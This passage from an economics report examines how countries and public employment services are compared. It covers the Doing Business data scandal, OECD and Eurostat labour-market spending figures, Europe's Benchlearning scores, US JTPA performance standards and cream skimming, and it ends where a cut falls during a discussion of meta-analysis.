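The attention a ranking draws helps only if the changes that raise a country's score also help the people they are meant for. Doshi and colleagues take no position on whether the reforms they counted were good, and compare the problem to teaching to the test. They cite a study by Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, who compared the rules recorded by Doing Business with what firms reported in World Bank surveys and found the two largely unrelated. Firms in some low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in higher-ranked countries. A government could therefore rise in the ranking by changing the law without shortening the wait for a permit.

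A score can also leave out the people a policy harms. Doing Business rewarded almost anything that saved firms time or money. Unions and the International Labour Organization objected that it left out deregulation's effects on workers, and the World Bank eventually removed the labour components from the index. That ended the pressure to weaken workers' protections, but the index still did not reward governments for helping people who had lost their jobs.

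The pressure eventually reached the people who compiled the figures. In June 2020, World Bank staff reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions of Doing Business. The bank paused the report and hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), examined improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. The bank ended Doing Business on 16 September 2021 (World Bank, 2021).

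Devex's *The World Bank's Doing Business scandal* reports that the investigators found that Jim Kim, then the bank's president, and Kristalina Georgieva, who later headed the IMF, had pressed staff over the 2018 edition. Georgieva disputed the findings about her role. According to Devex, the investigators also wrote that she approved changes that "could be justified in light of differing expert opinions".

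That phrase describes a weakness of any index built on judgement. Where experts could reasonably give either of two grades, someone who wants a particular result can pick the convenient one, and when countries' scores are close, a small change may be enough to alter a country's rank. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Paul Romer, a former chief economist of the bank, recalls that before the scandal broke he felt "deep concern" about how easily someone could manipulate the rankings.

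Bad data can also spread because indices reuse each other's data. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group notes that the World Economic Forum used Doing Business figures in its competitiveness index. The Economist Intelligence Unit took the number of days needed to start a business and the strength of insolvency law from the World Bank. These two indicators make up 2% of the Automation Readiness Index, nearly the same weight as retraining for displaced workers.

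One response is to publish the data without ranks. Steve Hanke of the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argued that this would destroy the credibility of Doing Business and its usefulness as a policy tool. He may have been right that fewer people would have noticed it. But attention does harm when the score is a poor guide to what works, and for retraining the harm could be serious. The Automation Readiness Index gives a review of new forms of employment as many points as retraining for displaced workers. A few officials can produce the review, while a serious retraining scheme needs teachers, places and several years of funding. A minister who wants to raise the country's rank by next year will commission the review. Employment offices face a similar temptation when ministries judge them by their results.

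A rank would be a safer incentive if a country could raise it only by helping more people into work. Doing Business never came close to rewarding only real improvements, even though it tracked days and fees, which are far easier to measure than the effect of a training course. Until those effects can be measured well enough to compare countries, it would be better to publish the separate grades and, where a rank is unavoidable, to give it as a range of possible places. Ministers would then have less to boast about and less reason to chase a single place.

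## Comparing countries by what they spend

Denmark spent 1.51% of its gross domestic product (GDP) on active labour-market policy in 2022, and the United States spent 0.08%. Such figures indicate a policy's scale, which an analyst's grade often does not. They come mainly from state budgets and agencies' accounts, as the OECD's *Public spending on labour markets* explains. The European Commission uses its own version of these figures for routine monitoring and benchmarking, according to its *Labour market policies (LMP) in the European Union in 2022* (2025). The OECD treats this spending as one indicator of how well countries cope with digital change.

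### What the databases count

The Commission and the OECD sort programmes into almost the same categories but group them under different names. There is no category 3 because the Commission merged job rotation into category 4.

| Category | Commission's group | OECD's group |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employment services and administration | Services | Active |
| 2. Training | Measures | Active |
| 4. Employment incentives, such as hiring subsidies | Measures | Active |
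| 5. Sheltered and supported employment, rehabilitation | Measures | Active |
| 6. Direct job creation | Measures | Active |
| 7. Start-up incentives | Measures | Active |
| 8. Unemployment benefits and other income support | Support | Passive |
| 9. Early retirement | Support | Passive |

For EU countries and Norway, the OECD reuses the Commission's data except in category 1. In that category, according to the OECD's (2018) review of its own work with these data, the Commission compared only services to clients. The OECD also counts the cost of administering programmes and benefits, because otherwise a country that invested in good computer systems instead of front-line counsellors would seem to spend less on helping people.

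Outside category 1, a programme normally counts only if it targets people with difficulties in the labour market. The European Commission's *Labour market policies (LMP) database* lists three such groups: the unemployed, workers at risk of losing their jobs, and people outside the labour force who would like to work. This rule excludes most training for people in work, and training that employers pay for is not public spending. If an insurer dismisses its claims clerks and the state pays to retrain them, the cost is therefore included in the total, but it is not if the insurer pays for the same course before their jobs disappear.

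The rule also excludes help that is open to everyone. In the United States, workers can pay for vocational courses with Pell Grants, which depend on income, not employment status. The OECD found that many unemployed adults in the United States and Australia take part in vocational training, but that most of the public money behind it goes unreported. Cheap premises for new businesses count in full if they are reserved for unemployed founders but not at all if any new business can use them, so a government can increase its recorded effort by offering a service to fewer people.

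The spending data also omit some regional programmes. Countries supply the data voluntarily, and the European Commission acknowledges that some have difficulty reporting these programmes and that it cannot estimate how much is missing. Australia's figure in the OECD data omits state and regional policies, although the states manage the main public training institutions.

The databases also move money from passive to active spending when a benefit recipient starts a course. If the course takes up a significant part of the week, the trainee's unemployment benefit counts as training expenditure, because in other countries a training allowance does the same job. The sums can be large. In one Austrian programme that the OECD examined, courses cost about €1,500 per participant-year, a tenth of the average unemployment insurance payment. Suppose a government sends 1,000 benefit recipients on courses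 at that price, and the courses are just long enough to qualify:

new spending on courses = 1,000 × €1,500 = €1.5 million

benefits moved into the training category = 1,000 × €15,000 = €15 million

Recorded active spending rises by €16.5 million, eleven times the €1.5 million the government has added. If the courses were slightly too short to qualify, the other €15 million would still be recorded as passive spending.

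### Three orders from one set of accounts

The most recent year for which the OECD figures cover European, Asian and American countries together is 2022. They appear in JILPT's *Public expenditure on labour market programmes as a percentage of GDP* (2026), a table for 17 countries from a Japanese research institute. From them one can calculate active spending as a share of GDP or as a share of all labour-market spending, benefits included. A comparison per unemployed person also needs the unemployment rate:

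spending as a share of GDP ÷ unemployment rate = spending per unemployed person ÷ GDP per member of the labour force

The result shows how much a country spends on each unemployed person relative to what its economy produces. The table uses unemployment rates from the bank MUFG's chart of OECD data, *Labor Market Stability Across Most OECD Member States* (2025). Ranks among the six countries are in brackets.

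| Country | Active spending, % of GDP | Per unemployed person, % of GDP per member of the labour force | Active share of all labour-market spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1.51 (1st) | 24.8 (1st) | 70% (2nd) |
| Sweden | 0.99 (2nd) | 11.4 (joint 4th) | 79% (1st) |
| Germany | 0.53 (3rd) | 13.6 (3rd) | 41% (joint 5th) |
| South Korea | 0.46 (4th) | 18.4 (2nd) | 45% (4th) |
| Japan | 0.30 (5th) | 11.5 (joint 4th) | 63% (3rd) |
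| United States | 0.08 (6th) | 1.9 (6th) | 42% (joint 5th) |

The middle column is only illustrative, because it divides spending from 2022 by unemployment from 2025. If German unemployment were 2.9% instead of 3.9%, Germany's figure would match South Korea's. Sweden's fall is harder to dismiss, because Sweden spends almost twice as large a share of GDP as Germany but has more than twice the unemployment rate.

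The last column has a different weakness because a country can improve its position by cutting benefits. If Germany halved its passive spending and changed nothing else, its active share would rise from 41% to 58%. The United States matches Germany on this measure because it spends little on either kind of help.

Denmark has the highest active spending of the 17 countries, but more than half of it, 0.88% of GDP, goes on sheltered and supported employment and rehabilitation. This category includes "flex jobs", permanent wage subsidies for people whose capacity to work is permanently reduced, which cost over 0.5% of GDP when the OECD reviewed the data. That may be an excellent policy, but it doesn't help a healthy claims clerk whose job has been automated. Without this category, Denmark would fall to fifth, behind Sweden, France, Luxembourg and Finland.

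Sweden spends little on training. TUAC's *Time to Activate Labour Market Policies* (2025), a paper from the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, reports that Swedish spending on training fell from almost 1% of GDP in 1992 to 0.06% in 2022. South Korea spends 0.08%, Germany 0.16% and Denmark 0.23%. France spends the most of the 17 countries, at 0.35%. Someone looking for a model of large-scale retraining would therefore start with a different country from someone looking for high overall spending on active labour market policies.

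Comparisons also depend on the year of the data. Italy has the highest total in the Japanese table, 3.08% of GDP, but its figure dates from 2020, when the pandemic had pushed up income support. By 2023 it had fallen to 1.56%, according to Eurostat data in IZ Bratislava's *Public expenditure on labour market policies as % of GDP*. The Netherlands had the highest active spending in Europe in 2021, at 1.41% of GDP, according to Eurostat figures in Páleník's *Public expenditure on active labour market policies*. The OECD figure for 2022 was 0.61%, lower than in seven other countries. The two sources treat employment services differently, but that explains little of the fall.

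Newer totals, which include benefits, are available for some European countries. IZ Bratislava reports 2.15% for Denmark and 1.42% for Germany in 2024, and 1.28% for Sweden in 2023. Active spending averaged 0.41% of GDP across OECD countries in 2023, which TUAC describes as the lowest since the series began in 2004. Training made up about a quarter of that, and its share of GDP had fallen by 30% since 2010.

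### Staff and budgets in Europe's employment services

Money for programmes is of limited use without caseworkers to run them. *Trends in PES* (Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a report for the European Commission, compared the resources of Europe's public employment services. Between 2023 and 2025, twelve services gained staff and twenty lost staff. Three quarters of the services named limited staff as a current challenge, and almost as many named larger caseloads.

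The services spent 0.8% of their countries' combined GDP in 2024. Their spending was almost unchanged from 2010 in cash terms, but 25.2% lower after inflation. Real spending fell by 26.2% between 2010 and 2019, rose by 70.7% in 2020, when the pandemic began, and then fell again. The number of registered jobseekers also declined for much of the period, so real spending per jobseeker probably fell by less than 25.2%.

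These budgets are a poor measure of help with finding work, because 54.2% of the money went on social benefits, 27.4% on active programmes and 10.1% on staff. Total spending rose by 6.2% in 2024, mainly because benefits cost more. It rose by 8.4% on average in services that pay benefits and fell by 4.9% in those that do not. A service can therefore look better resourced because more people are out of work, even though its caseworkers have no more time for each person.

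Staff numbers are also hard to compare. Germany's service reports more than 60,000 full-time posts, but this excludes the joint centres that serve people on basic social security. Norway's figure includes an estimated 5,000 to 7,000 people who administer social services in municipalities. The Netherlands leaves out call-centre staff. Ireland's service is part of a government department, which makes it hard to say who works on job placement. Six services told Jalvingh and colleagues that their definition of staff differed from the European one. A ranking of countries by jobseekers per staff member would therefore partly reflect how they organise their ministries. Changes over time within one service are more informative, provided its responsibilities stay the same.

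### When unemployment drives spending

Even perfect accounts would not show whether spending reduces unemployment, because unemployment also changes spending. Suppose a country has a GDP of €40 billion, 100,000 unemployed people and a retraining programme that has no effect. A foreign recession then doubles unemployment but, for simplicity, leaves GDP unchanged.

| | Before | After, with a fixed budget | After, with automatic enrolment |
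|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Programme budget | €200 million | €200 million | €400 million |
| Spending per unemployed person | €2,000 | €1,000 | €2,000 |
| Spending as a share of GDP | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Spending data can make a programme appear to lower or raise unemployment even when it has no effect and the policy rule has not changed. If the budget is fixed, spending per unemployed person halves when unemployment doubles. A researcher who plots one against the other will find that low spending goes with high unemployment, and may conclude that the programme works. If enrolment is automatic, every newly unemployed person gets a place, so spending as a share of GDP doubles when unemployment does. A researcher who uses that measure may conclude that the programme causes unemployment.

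Most governments probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If spending rises in proportion to unemployment raised to the power k, where 0 is a fixed budget and 1 is automatic enrolment, then

spending as a share of GDP rises with unemployment to the power k

spending per unemployed person rises with unemployment to the power k − 1

The two measures move in opposite directions as unemployment changes, for any k between 0 and 1. At k = 0.5, doubling unemployment raises spending as a share of GDP by 41% and lowers spending per unemployed person by 29%. A programme with no effect on unemployment would therefore look harmful if spending were measured as a share of GDP, but helpful if it were measured per unemployed person.

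The pandemic resembled the automatic case. Average active spending in the OECD jumped in 2020, but the jump disappears when TUAC divides spending by the unemployment rate. TUAC treats the adjusted figure as a better guide to governments' ambition. That is reasonable for 2020, but in a country with a fixed budget, the adjusted figure would fall in any recession and make the government look less ambitious.

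Long-run trends can mislead in the same way. Unemployment was lower in 2022 than in 2012 in 33 of the 38 OECD countries. Of the 21 countries with spending figures for both 2002 and 2022, only six spent a larger share of GDP on active programmes in 2022. Unemployment rates in Poland and Ireland fell by about 70% in the decade to 2022, and both countries have substantially reduced training spending since the 1990s. Countries with fewer unemployed people need fewer courses, so these trends are not evidence that cutting training reduced unemployment.

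### What a cross-country regression would have to do

Economists try to separate the two directions with regressions that follow many countries over many years. A typical equation is

unemployment = b × spending + effects of other institutions + country effect + year effect + error

The number of interest is b, the change in unemployment associated with one more unit of spending. The country effect removes permanent differences between countries, such as a long tradition of apprenticeships, and the year effect removes shocks that hit every country equally. So b shows whether unemployment fell in a country when its spending rose by more than elsewhere. This is a much better comparison than Denmark against the United States in a single year, but it does not remove reverse causation, because a recession that hits one country harder than others changes both its unemployment and its spending.

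Using last year's spending does little to solve the problem, because unemployment persists. This year's unemployment cannot affect last year's budget, but it is often high because last year's was. Suppose unemployment jumps from 5% to 10% and is still 9% a year later. With a fixed budget, last year's spending per unemployed person was half its normal level and this year's unemployment is nearly double its normal level, so the false relationship is almost as strong as before. Dividing the budget by a country's long-run average unemployment removes the mechanical fall in spending per person, but it does not correct for governments spending more because they are worried about unemployment.

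A stronger remedy is to find something that changes spending and affects unemployment in no other way. A change of government can change spending because parties differ in how much they support public training. But they also differ on taxes, benefits and dismissal rules, and a new government may change all of them in its first budget. The estimated effect of training would then include the effects of those other changes.

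The spending data are also hard to compare over time because the classification changed. The OECD used one classification for 1985 to 2002. Eurostat introduced a somewhat different one, starting with data for 1998, and the OECD later adopted most of it. A researcher who simply joins the two series may mistake a change in definition for a change in policy.

There are also too few countries. Suppose a researcher compares 25 countries in a single year and wants to allow for eight other institutions, such as the level and duration of benefits, employment protection and the way unions bargain. If the effect of spending may also depend on each of the eight, the researcher has to estimate 17 effects and a constant from 25 observations.

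Defenders of these regressions have a good reply, which is that panel data multiply the observations. Twenty years for 25 countries make 500. But neighbouring years are not independent pieces of evidence, because budgets and unemployment change slowly. A rule of thumb for long series is

effective observations = actual observations × (1 − rs) ÷ (1 + rs)

where r is the share of a deviation in spending that carries over to the next year, and s is the same for the unexplained part of unemployment. If both are 0.9, the 500 observations contain about as much information as 52 independent ones. If changes in other institutions also account for 90% of the variation in spending, only a tenth of that information concerns spending alone. The researcher is left with the equivalent of about five observations.

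Their other reply is that the effects of institutions depend on one another. Training may work better where benefits give people time to finish a course, or where the employment service checks that they keep looking for work, so it may be a mistake to try to estimate the effect of training alone. This is persuasive as economics, but testing it takes more data. If half the countries have strict job-search checks and half do not, estimating the difference between the two groups' effects as precisely as the average effect takes about four times as much data. A regression may do better at judging a whole package of policies, provided enough countries adopted the package at different times for unrelated reasons.

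National regressions do have one advantage over evaluations of participants, since in principle they include crowding out, the jobs that trainees take from other people. The difficulty is that the effect they are looking for is probably small. Suppose a country doubles its training budget from 0.1% to 0.2% of GDP, and GDP is €100,000 per member of the labour force. The extra money comes to €100 per member. At €62,500 for each extra person in work, the cost in the invented Country B whose course worked well, it would reduce unemployment by

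€100 ÷ €62,500 = 0.16 percentage points

If each effect lasted five years, the reduction would build up to 0.8 points. Suppose that unexplained movements in unemployment are typically about 1.5 points, and that countries' training budgets typically vary by 0.1% of GDP. With the equivalent of five observations, the margin of error on the estimate is at least 1.3 points either way. With all 52 observations, it would still be about 0.4 points. A programme as good as Country B's could easily show no apparent effect in the regression, and an estimated reduction of several points would be a reason to suspect reverse causation before crediting the training.

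## Comparing employment services by their results

Europe's public employment services compare their results through Benchlearning, a scheme that combines benchmarking with visits and advice from colleagues abroad. It covers the 27 EU countries, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. It produces figures on results and also scores how well each service works as an organisation.

### What the indicators count

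Each year the public employment services (PES) supply data for eight compulsory indicators, which the European PES Network lists in *European Network of Public Employment Services* (2024).

| Indicator | Measured as |
|---|---|
| Unemployed people who move into work | Share of registered unemployed people |
| People who leave the unemployment register | Share of registered unemployed people |
| Moves into work within 6 and 12 months | Share of all moves into work |
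| New clients who were previously outside the labour force | Share of all new registrations |
| Vacancies filled | Share of vacancies that employers notified |
| The service's part in finding people's current jobs | Answers to the EU's Labour Force Survey |
| Jobseekers' satisfaction | Overall rating |
| Employers' satisfaction | Overall rating |

None of the eight includes a comparison group, and some count things that are not clearly successes, such as departures from the register. People leave the register when they find a job, but also when they give up or move away. *Comparative Study on Western Balkans PES Performance* (Scharle, 2018) covers six economies outside the EU that tried the European method. In Serbia, departures in 2017 equalled 114.7% of the unemployed people on the register, which is possible because departures add up over a year, but moves into work equalled only 41.3%.

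A service can score lower on the indicator for fast moves into work because it places more people. Suppose 300 clients of each of two services find work within a year, and one service also places 100 people who have been unemployed for longer. That service scores 75% (300 ÷ 400), while the other scores 100%. The indicator for all moves into work would rank them correctly, so it is safer to read the eight indicators together than one at a time.

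### Allowing for clients and local conditions

In Kosovo, 6.5% of registered unemployed people moved into work in 2017, compared with 47.7% in North Macedonia in 2016. But a counsellor in Kosovo had around 1,100 clients, while one in North Macedonia had 300 to 600. Registers also contain different kinds of people. In most of the region, according to Scharle, registering gives people access to free health care or social benefits. If 400 out of 1,000 jobseekers find work, the rate is 40%. If another 600 people register only for the health care, the rate drops to 25%, although the service has done nothing differently.

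Scharle could not correct for such differences with only six economies. The EU's network has about thirty services, and Fertig analysed their results in 2017. Scharle, Adamecz and Nunn (2017) explain in *Performance, Accountability and Links with Benchlearning* that Fertig averaged several outcome indicators over 2010–15 and 2014–15, adjusted them for context and sorted the services into performance groups.

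Like Mandon's gaps in AI preparedness, an adjusted result is usually the actual result minus the expected one, which here comes from services with similar clients and labour markets. It has two parts:

adjusted result = (this service's effect − the usual effect) + its clients' unmeasured advantages

Differences in clients' prospects without help can obscure differences in the effects of services. Suppose the effects typically vary by 2 percentage points and the prospects by 10. If the two are unrelated, differences in effects account for about 4% of the variation in raw results (2² ÷ (2² + 10²)). If adjustment halves the variation in prospects to 5 points, the share rises to 14%. The adjusted results are then more than three times as informative as the raw ones, but most of their variation still comes from clients' prospects. To raise the share to half, the adjustment would have to reduce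 the variation in prospects to 2 points.

Adjusting results for local conditions can hide a service's poor work as well as its success. A service that neglects its clients will gradually accumulate more clients who are long-term unemployed. If analysts treat the share of these clients as a local condition and adjust for it, years of poor work will lower the result they expect from the service.

### Scoring how a service works

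Assessors look at how staff run the service in the other half of the exercise. They use a list of 29 practices, known as performance enablers, from setting targets to working with employers. Staff first score their own service from 1 to 6 on each practice, at four stages: whether they plan it, carry it out, check how it went and act on what they find. A visiting team then scores the same practices. Scharle describes a typical team as two people from other countries' services, two European Commission officials and two outside experts. The process takes 11 to 15 weeks, not counting the assessors' training.

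Both sets of assessors compare the service with a written description of an "ideal PES", which draws on a general model of organisational excellence, according to the European Commission's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Because services aren't scored against each other, every service could in principle score 6. This avoids a fault of the readiness indices, in which another government's actions can change a country's score.

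The network also converted the scores into broad grades, using a rule that loses a lot of detail. A service was graded "mature" in a practice area if it scored at least 5 at all four stages, and "well-developed" if it scored at least 4 at three of them. Scores of 6, 6, 6 and 4 and scores of 4, 4, 4 and 1 therefore both earned "well-developed", though their averages are 5.5 and 3.25. Scharle and colleagues report that in the first round of visits, in 2015 and 2016, nine services were well-developed or mature in managing performance, eleven were one grade lower and nine were in the lowest grade. Most services were worse at using performance data than at collecting them.

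The reliability of the scores depends on who awards them. In the Western Balkans, staff and outside assessors gave the same score about two thirds of the time. The outsiders were stricter in about 30% of cases and more generous in 5%. Scharle takes this to mean that staff were reflecting on their work rather than trying to look good. That is plausible, but outsiders who had seen the staff's scores may also have been reluctant to change them. Twelve of the 31 visiting colleagues had no training in the method, and some visits were too short to discuss every practice in detail.

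Scharle warns that scores are not fully comparable between economies, because assessment teams interpret the scale differently. The six Balkan economies averaged about 3.4, similar to most post-socialist EU countries. But their assessors came from neighbouring services, while the EU countries' assessors often knew more advanced ones, so the Balkan scores may be too high. A service can still use its scores to find its own weak points, but the difference in assessors affects any ranking of economies.

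After the visit, the service receives a report with recommendations, and a year later it describes what it has changed. The European Commission's *Application of Decision 573/2014/EU on enhanced cooperation between Public Employment Services (PES)* (2017) gives examples from the first round. Malta set up a unit to deal with employers, and Lithuania created a quality control division. Ireland began a large programme of evaluations and increased its contact with jobseekers, especially vulnerable ones.

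### Six practices that went with better results

With scores for practices and figures for results, analysts could check whether the two went together. Scharle reports that 17 of the 29 practices had a link with re-employment rates after allowing for context. According to Fertig's analysis, six were closely correlated with success in reducing unemployment among both young and low-skilled people:

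- evaluating services before and after introducing them
- profiling, which means estimating how much help each jobseeker needs
- having a strategy for getting jobseekers into work, including what to contract out
- giving staff good IT and other support
- deciding which contacts should take place online, by phone or in person
- acting on the results of performance monitoring

Setting targets and turning them into indicators was less useful. Services that did this well had more clients leave for unsubsidised jobs, but Scharle and colleagues report no link with fast placement or with the placement of young or low-skilled jobseekers.

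Luck probably did not produce all six. If none of the 29 practices mattered, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce one or two apparent successes for each group of jobseekers (29 × 0.05 = 1.45), and rarely the same ones for both groups. But the tests are not independent, because a well-run service tends to score well on many practices at once, and a young person with few qualifications belongs to both groups. A single coincidence, such as a few well-run services being in countries that recovered quickly from the financial crisis, could therefore appear as several findings.

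Thirty services are also too few to show how strong each link is. If the measured correlation is 0.5, the true one could be from about 0.17 to 0.73. A sample this small cannot show which of the 29 practices matters once the others are taken into account. A regression with all 29 practices and a constant has 30 unknowns, so it would fit the results of 30 services perfectly even if the scores were random numbers.

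The larger problem is that good practice may coincide with other national advantages. Scharle and colleagues note that scores for performance management are significantly correlated with ratings of government effectiveness. Countries with effective governments may also have better schools and courts, which help people find jobs whatever the employment service does. Fertig's adjustment would have to account for all of these differences. Causation may also run the other way, since a service with a shrinking caseload has more time to evaluate its programmes.

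So the six practices are good candidates for testing, but the correlation doesn't show that adopting one would help anybody into work. Researchers could use the repeated rounds of visits for a better test, checking whether services that improved on the six practices between rounds then achieved better adjusted results than services that did not. Like the country effect in the spending regressions, this would remove the effect of permanent differences between countries, but not the effect of an economic recovery that improved both the service and the labour market.

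The correlation has already influenced advice to the Western Balkans, where Scharle assumed it would also hold. Almost all the services there scored lower on the six practices than their own average. Scharle recommended better profiling, better tools for matching people to jobs, and impact evaluations, partly because these cost little compared with training programmes. The case for impact evaluations doesn't depend on the correlation, because the services could use them to find out which of their programmes work, and they can't find that out from any of the eight indicators.

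### What the participants use it for

The fourth round of visits began in January 2024. The European Commission counted 15 assessments that year and planned 16 more for 2025, when the round was due to end. Preparations for a fifth round are continuing in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU jobs network tackles AI ethics, green skills, and fair recruitment* (2026). In the first 15 assessments, services had made the most progress in working with partners. Many struggled with quality management and with combining online and face-to-face contact, which is one of the six practices in Fertig's analysis.

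The European Commission's *About the PES Network* lists the network's first aim as to "compare PES performance through benchmarking", where PES stands for public employment services. The services themselves talk more about the advice they get from each other. Estonia's service says it picked up practical tips from Austria on quality assessment and from Germany on evaluating programmes. Iceland's service followed up its assessment with coaching from Austria and two study visits to Estonia. The European Commission describes an atmosphere of "mutual support, collegial advice and trustful cooperation", and adds that the reports give managers evidence to justify reforms at home.

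This is a sensible use of imperfect comparisons, because an Icelandic manager who wants a better complaints procedure doesn't need to know whether Estonia ranks third or ninth in Europe. According to Scharle, the network has also learned that advice may be more effective when it comes from a service with similar institutions that is not too far ahead. A league table would instead point every service to the top-ranked country. But participants' satisfaction doesn't show that jobseekers get better results. A ministry would need indicators that track effects to learn which service helps its clients most.

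### Checking results against a randomised trial

The United States has tested whether such indicators do so. Under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), a federal training programme of the 1980s and 1990s, the authorities set performance standards for local training centres and paid bonuses for good results. The standards used participants' outcomes when they finished the programme or within a few months. As Heckman, Heinrich and Smith explain, following people for longer is expensive and delays feedback to managers. But the standards included no estimate of what participants would have achieved without the programme, even over those few months.

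A randomised trial of the same programme supplied the missing comparison. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) used it to check whether the short-run measures predicted the programme's long-run effects. The measures were "weakly, and sometimes perversely" related to those effects, meaning that better scores sometimes went with smaller benefits.

The check is difficult because a trial measures the average effect for a group, not the effect for each person. In a later chapter on the same data, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith used two methods that rest on different assumptions. They acknowledge important limitations in both, but both led to the same basic conclusion, that the usual short-run measures do not predict long-run effects. This agreement makes it less likely that one bad assumption produced the result.

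An invented example with three groups of trainees shows how a perverse result can arise.

| | Recently in work | Long out of work | Went on to college |
|---|---|---|---|
| In work three months after the course | 75% | 45% | 20% |
| Yearly earnings three years later | $16,000 | $10,500 | $12,000 |
| Control group's earnings at that time | $15,800 | $9,300 | $10,200 |
| Long-run effect of the course | $200 | $1,200 | $1,800 |

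If the authorities judged a centre by how many people had jobs after three months, it would look best by serving only people who had recently been in work, whom its course helps least. Students still on the course at that point would look like failures. A later count would correct this, but it would still favour centres that serve people who were recently in work, because they do well with or without the course.

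Services with better raw results can tend to have smaller effects, even if effects shrink only slightly as clients' prospects improve. In the example of context adjustment above, effects vary by 2 points and clients' prospects by 10. The correlation between raw results and effects is then about 0.2, assuming the effect is no smaller for clients with good prospects. If the effect is typically one point smaller where prospects are ten points better, because such clients have less room to improve, the correlation falls to about −0.3.

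The European indicators share both weaknesses of the American standards. Their measures of speed cover at most a year, and they have no comparison group. The JTPA was one American programme from decades ago, so it cannot settle how well Europe's indicators work today. It provided training, which often takes time to pay off, and a short-run measure may be a better guide to job-search help, whose main purpose is to get people into work sooner. Still, anyone who wants to treat the European indicators as a measure of effects should have to show that they track effects in Europe.

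### Choosing easier clients

Targets can also change whom an office helps. Heckman and colleagues found evidence that JTPA centres responded to their standards. Critics worry most that offices will respond by cream skimming, which means picking the clients most likely to succeed. Its counterpart is "parking", in which an office accepts people with poor prospects but does little for them.

Suppose an office has 100 training places and 200 applicants. Half the applicants have a 70% chance of finding work without the course, which adds 2 percentage points. The other half have a 35% chance, and the course adds 8 points. If the office trains the first group, 72 people will find work, two of them because of the course. If it trains the second group, 43 will find work, eight of them because of the course. A manager whose bonus depends on how many trainees find work will choose the first group.

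Context adjustment reduces this temptation. If the ministry expects 72% of the easier group and 43% of the harder group to find work, the office gains nothing by preferring one group to the other, but it can still choose within each group. Among the hard-to-place applicants, the more motivated half might have a 45% chance of finding work without help, and the other half a 25% chance. A caseworker notices this difference in motivation in an interview, but the register doesn't record it. An office that picks the motivated half will reach 53% and beat its target by 10 points, even though its course is no better than any other office's. Adjustment therefore works best when caseworkers know little about applicants that the ministry doesn't also know.

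Offices could also improve their figures by choosing when results count. Suppose 100 people finish a course and 60 of them have jobs. If results count only when the office closes a client's file, it could close the 60 successful files this year, leave the rest open, and report a 100% success rate. Measuring everyone a fixed time after they start prevents this, because the office no longer controls the date. It also stops an office from keeping dropouts out of its figures by never recording them as finished.

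Evidence from Europe suggests that selection is a problem when providers' pay depends on results. In their review of research, Scharle and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Rees and others, which found that creaming and parking were commonplace in Britain's Work Programme, which paid contractors by results. They also cite Dutch research that found caseload affected front-line welfare workers' performance more than performance management did. Workers with too many clients may concentrate on a few of them, so selection can happen even without a financial incentive.

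Cream skimming may do less total damage than critics expect. Heckman and colleagues estimated that the efficiency gains or losses from it under the JTPA were small. This fits their finding that short-run results are a poor guide to who benefits, since an office that selects people by their likely results will then end up with trainees who benefit about as much as anyone else. A small total effect does not help the people whom the office turns away because they would lower its measured results.

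Barnow and Smith argue that a performance system should ideally reward effects on earnings and service to hard-to-help people directly. They regard service as relatively simple to measure, since it only requires recording participants' characteristics. For example, a ministry could reserve places for long-term unemployed people, whatever indicators it used for results. An office could then no longer improve its figures by turning these people away, though a place would not guarantee them useful help.

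### Comparing effects instead of results

To find out which ways of running a service help jobseekers, researchers can compare effects across many local offices instead of comparing results. Each office assigns clients by lottery either to a programme or to a control group. Researchers then measure the effect in each office and check whether it is larger where staff follow a particular practice, such as giving each client more time:

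effect in an office = average effect + b × practice score + c × local conditions + unexplained part

The key number is b, the extra effect that goes with a higher practice score. This design overcomes the main weakness of Fertig's correlation. A local boom doesn't inflate an office's figure, because the control group benefits from it too. Picking easy clients doesn't inflate the figure either, as long as the office picks them before the lottery. The equation still includes local conditions because they may change how well the programme works.

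The lottery makes the estimate of each office's effect credible, but it does not show that the practice caused the differences between offices. Offices that give clients more time may also have better managers. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to assign the practice itself by lottery, for example by giving half the offices enough staff to halve their caseloads.

Countries could copy the design, but thirty national trials would not be enough. Suppose each country runs one trial with 500 participants and 500 controls. Chance alone would typically move each country's measured effect by about 3 points. If true effects also vary by 3 points for reasons unrelated to the practice, the margin of error on b would be about 1.6 points for a difference of one standard deviation in the practice score. The comparison could easily miss a practice that added one percentage point to the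 effect. If each country ran ten such trials in different local offices, making 300 in all, the margin would shrink to about 0.5 points.

The trials would also need a common design. Every office would have to measure employment the same length of time after the lottery, using comparable records, and researchers would have to know what help the control groups received. This last condition is the hardest to meet across borders. Public employment services rarely turn people away, so a trial usually compares extra help with ordinary help. If ordinary help is already good in Denmark and minimal elsewhere, the same extra hour with a caseworker may have a smaller effect in Denmark, which would make the better service look worse. Countries could avoid some of this by agreeing on what both groups receive, but few ministries would reduce their normal service to match another country's.

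Comparing offices within each country avoids most of these differences, because offices in one country usually share the same benefit rules and records. But it can only test practices that vary between those offices. A national IT system or a rule on when benefits stop applies to every office in a country, so 300 offices in 30 countries provide only 30 cases for testing it.

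## Whether programmes have different effects in different countries

Identical trials in thirty countries would be the best evidence on whether programmes work better in some countries than in others. Without them, researchers pool existing evaluations in a meta-analysis, which looks for patterns in the estimates from many separate studies. In *What Works?*, Card, Kluve and Weber (2015) assembled 857 estimates from 207 studies of labour-market programmes in 47 countries.

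The review included only studies that compared participants with similar people who did not take part, or that corrected statistically for who took part. About two thirds of the estimates are for ordinary registered unemployed people and the rest are for long-term unemployed or disadvantaged people, so they are not direct evidence on workers displaced by automation. The estimates also omit crowding out, which happens when participants take jobs that other people would have got.

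### What an estimate is made of

Card and colleagues treat every estimate as a sum of three parts:

estimated effect = part explained by the programme, its participants and its setting + unexplained variation + sampling error

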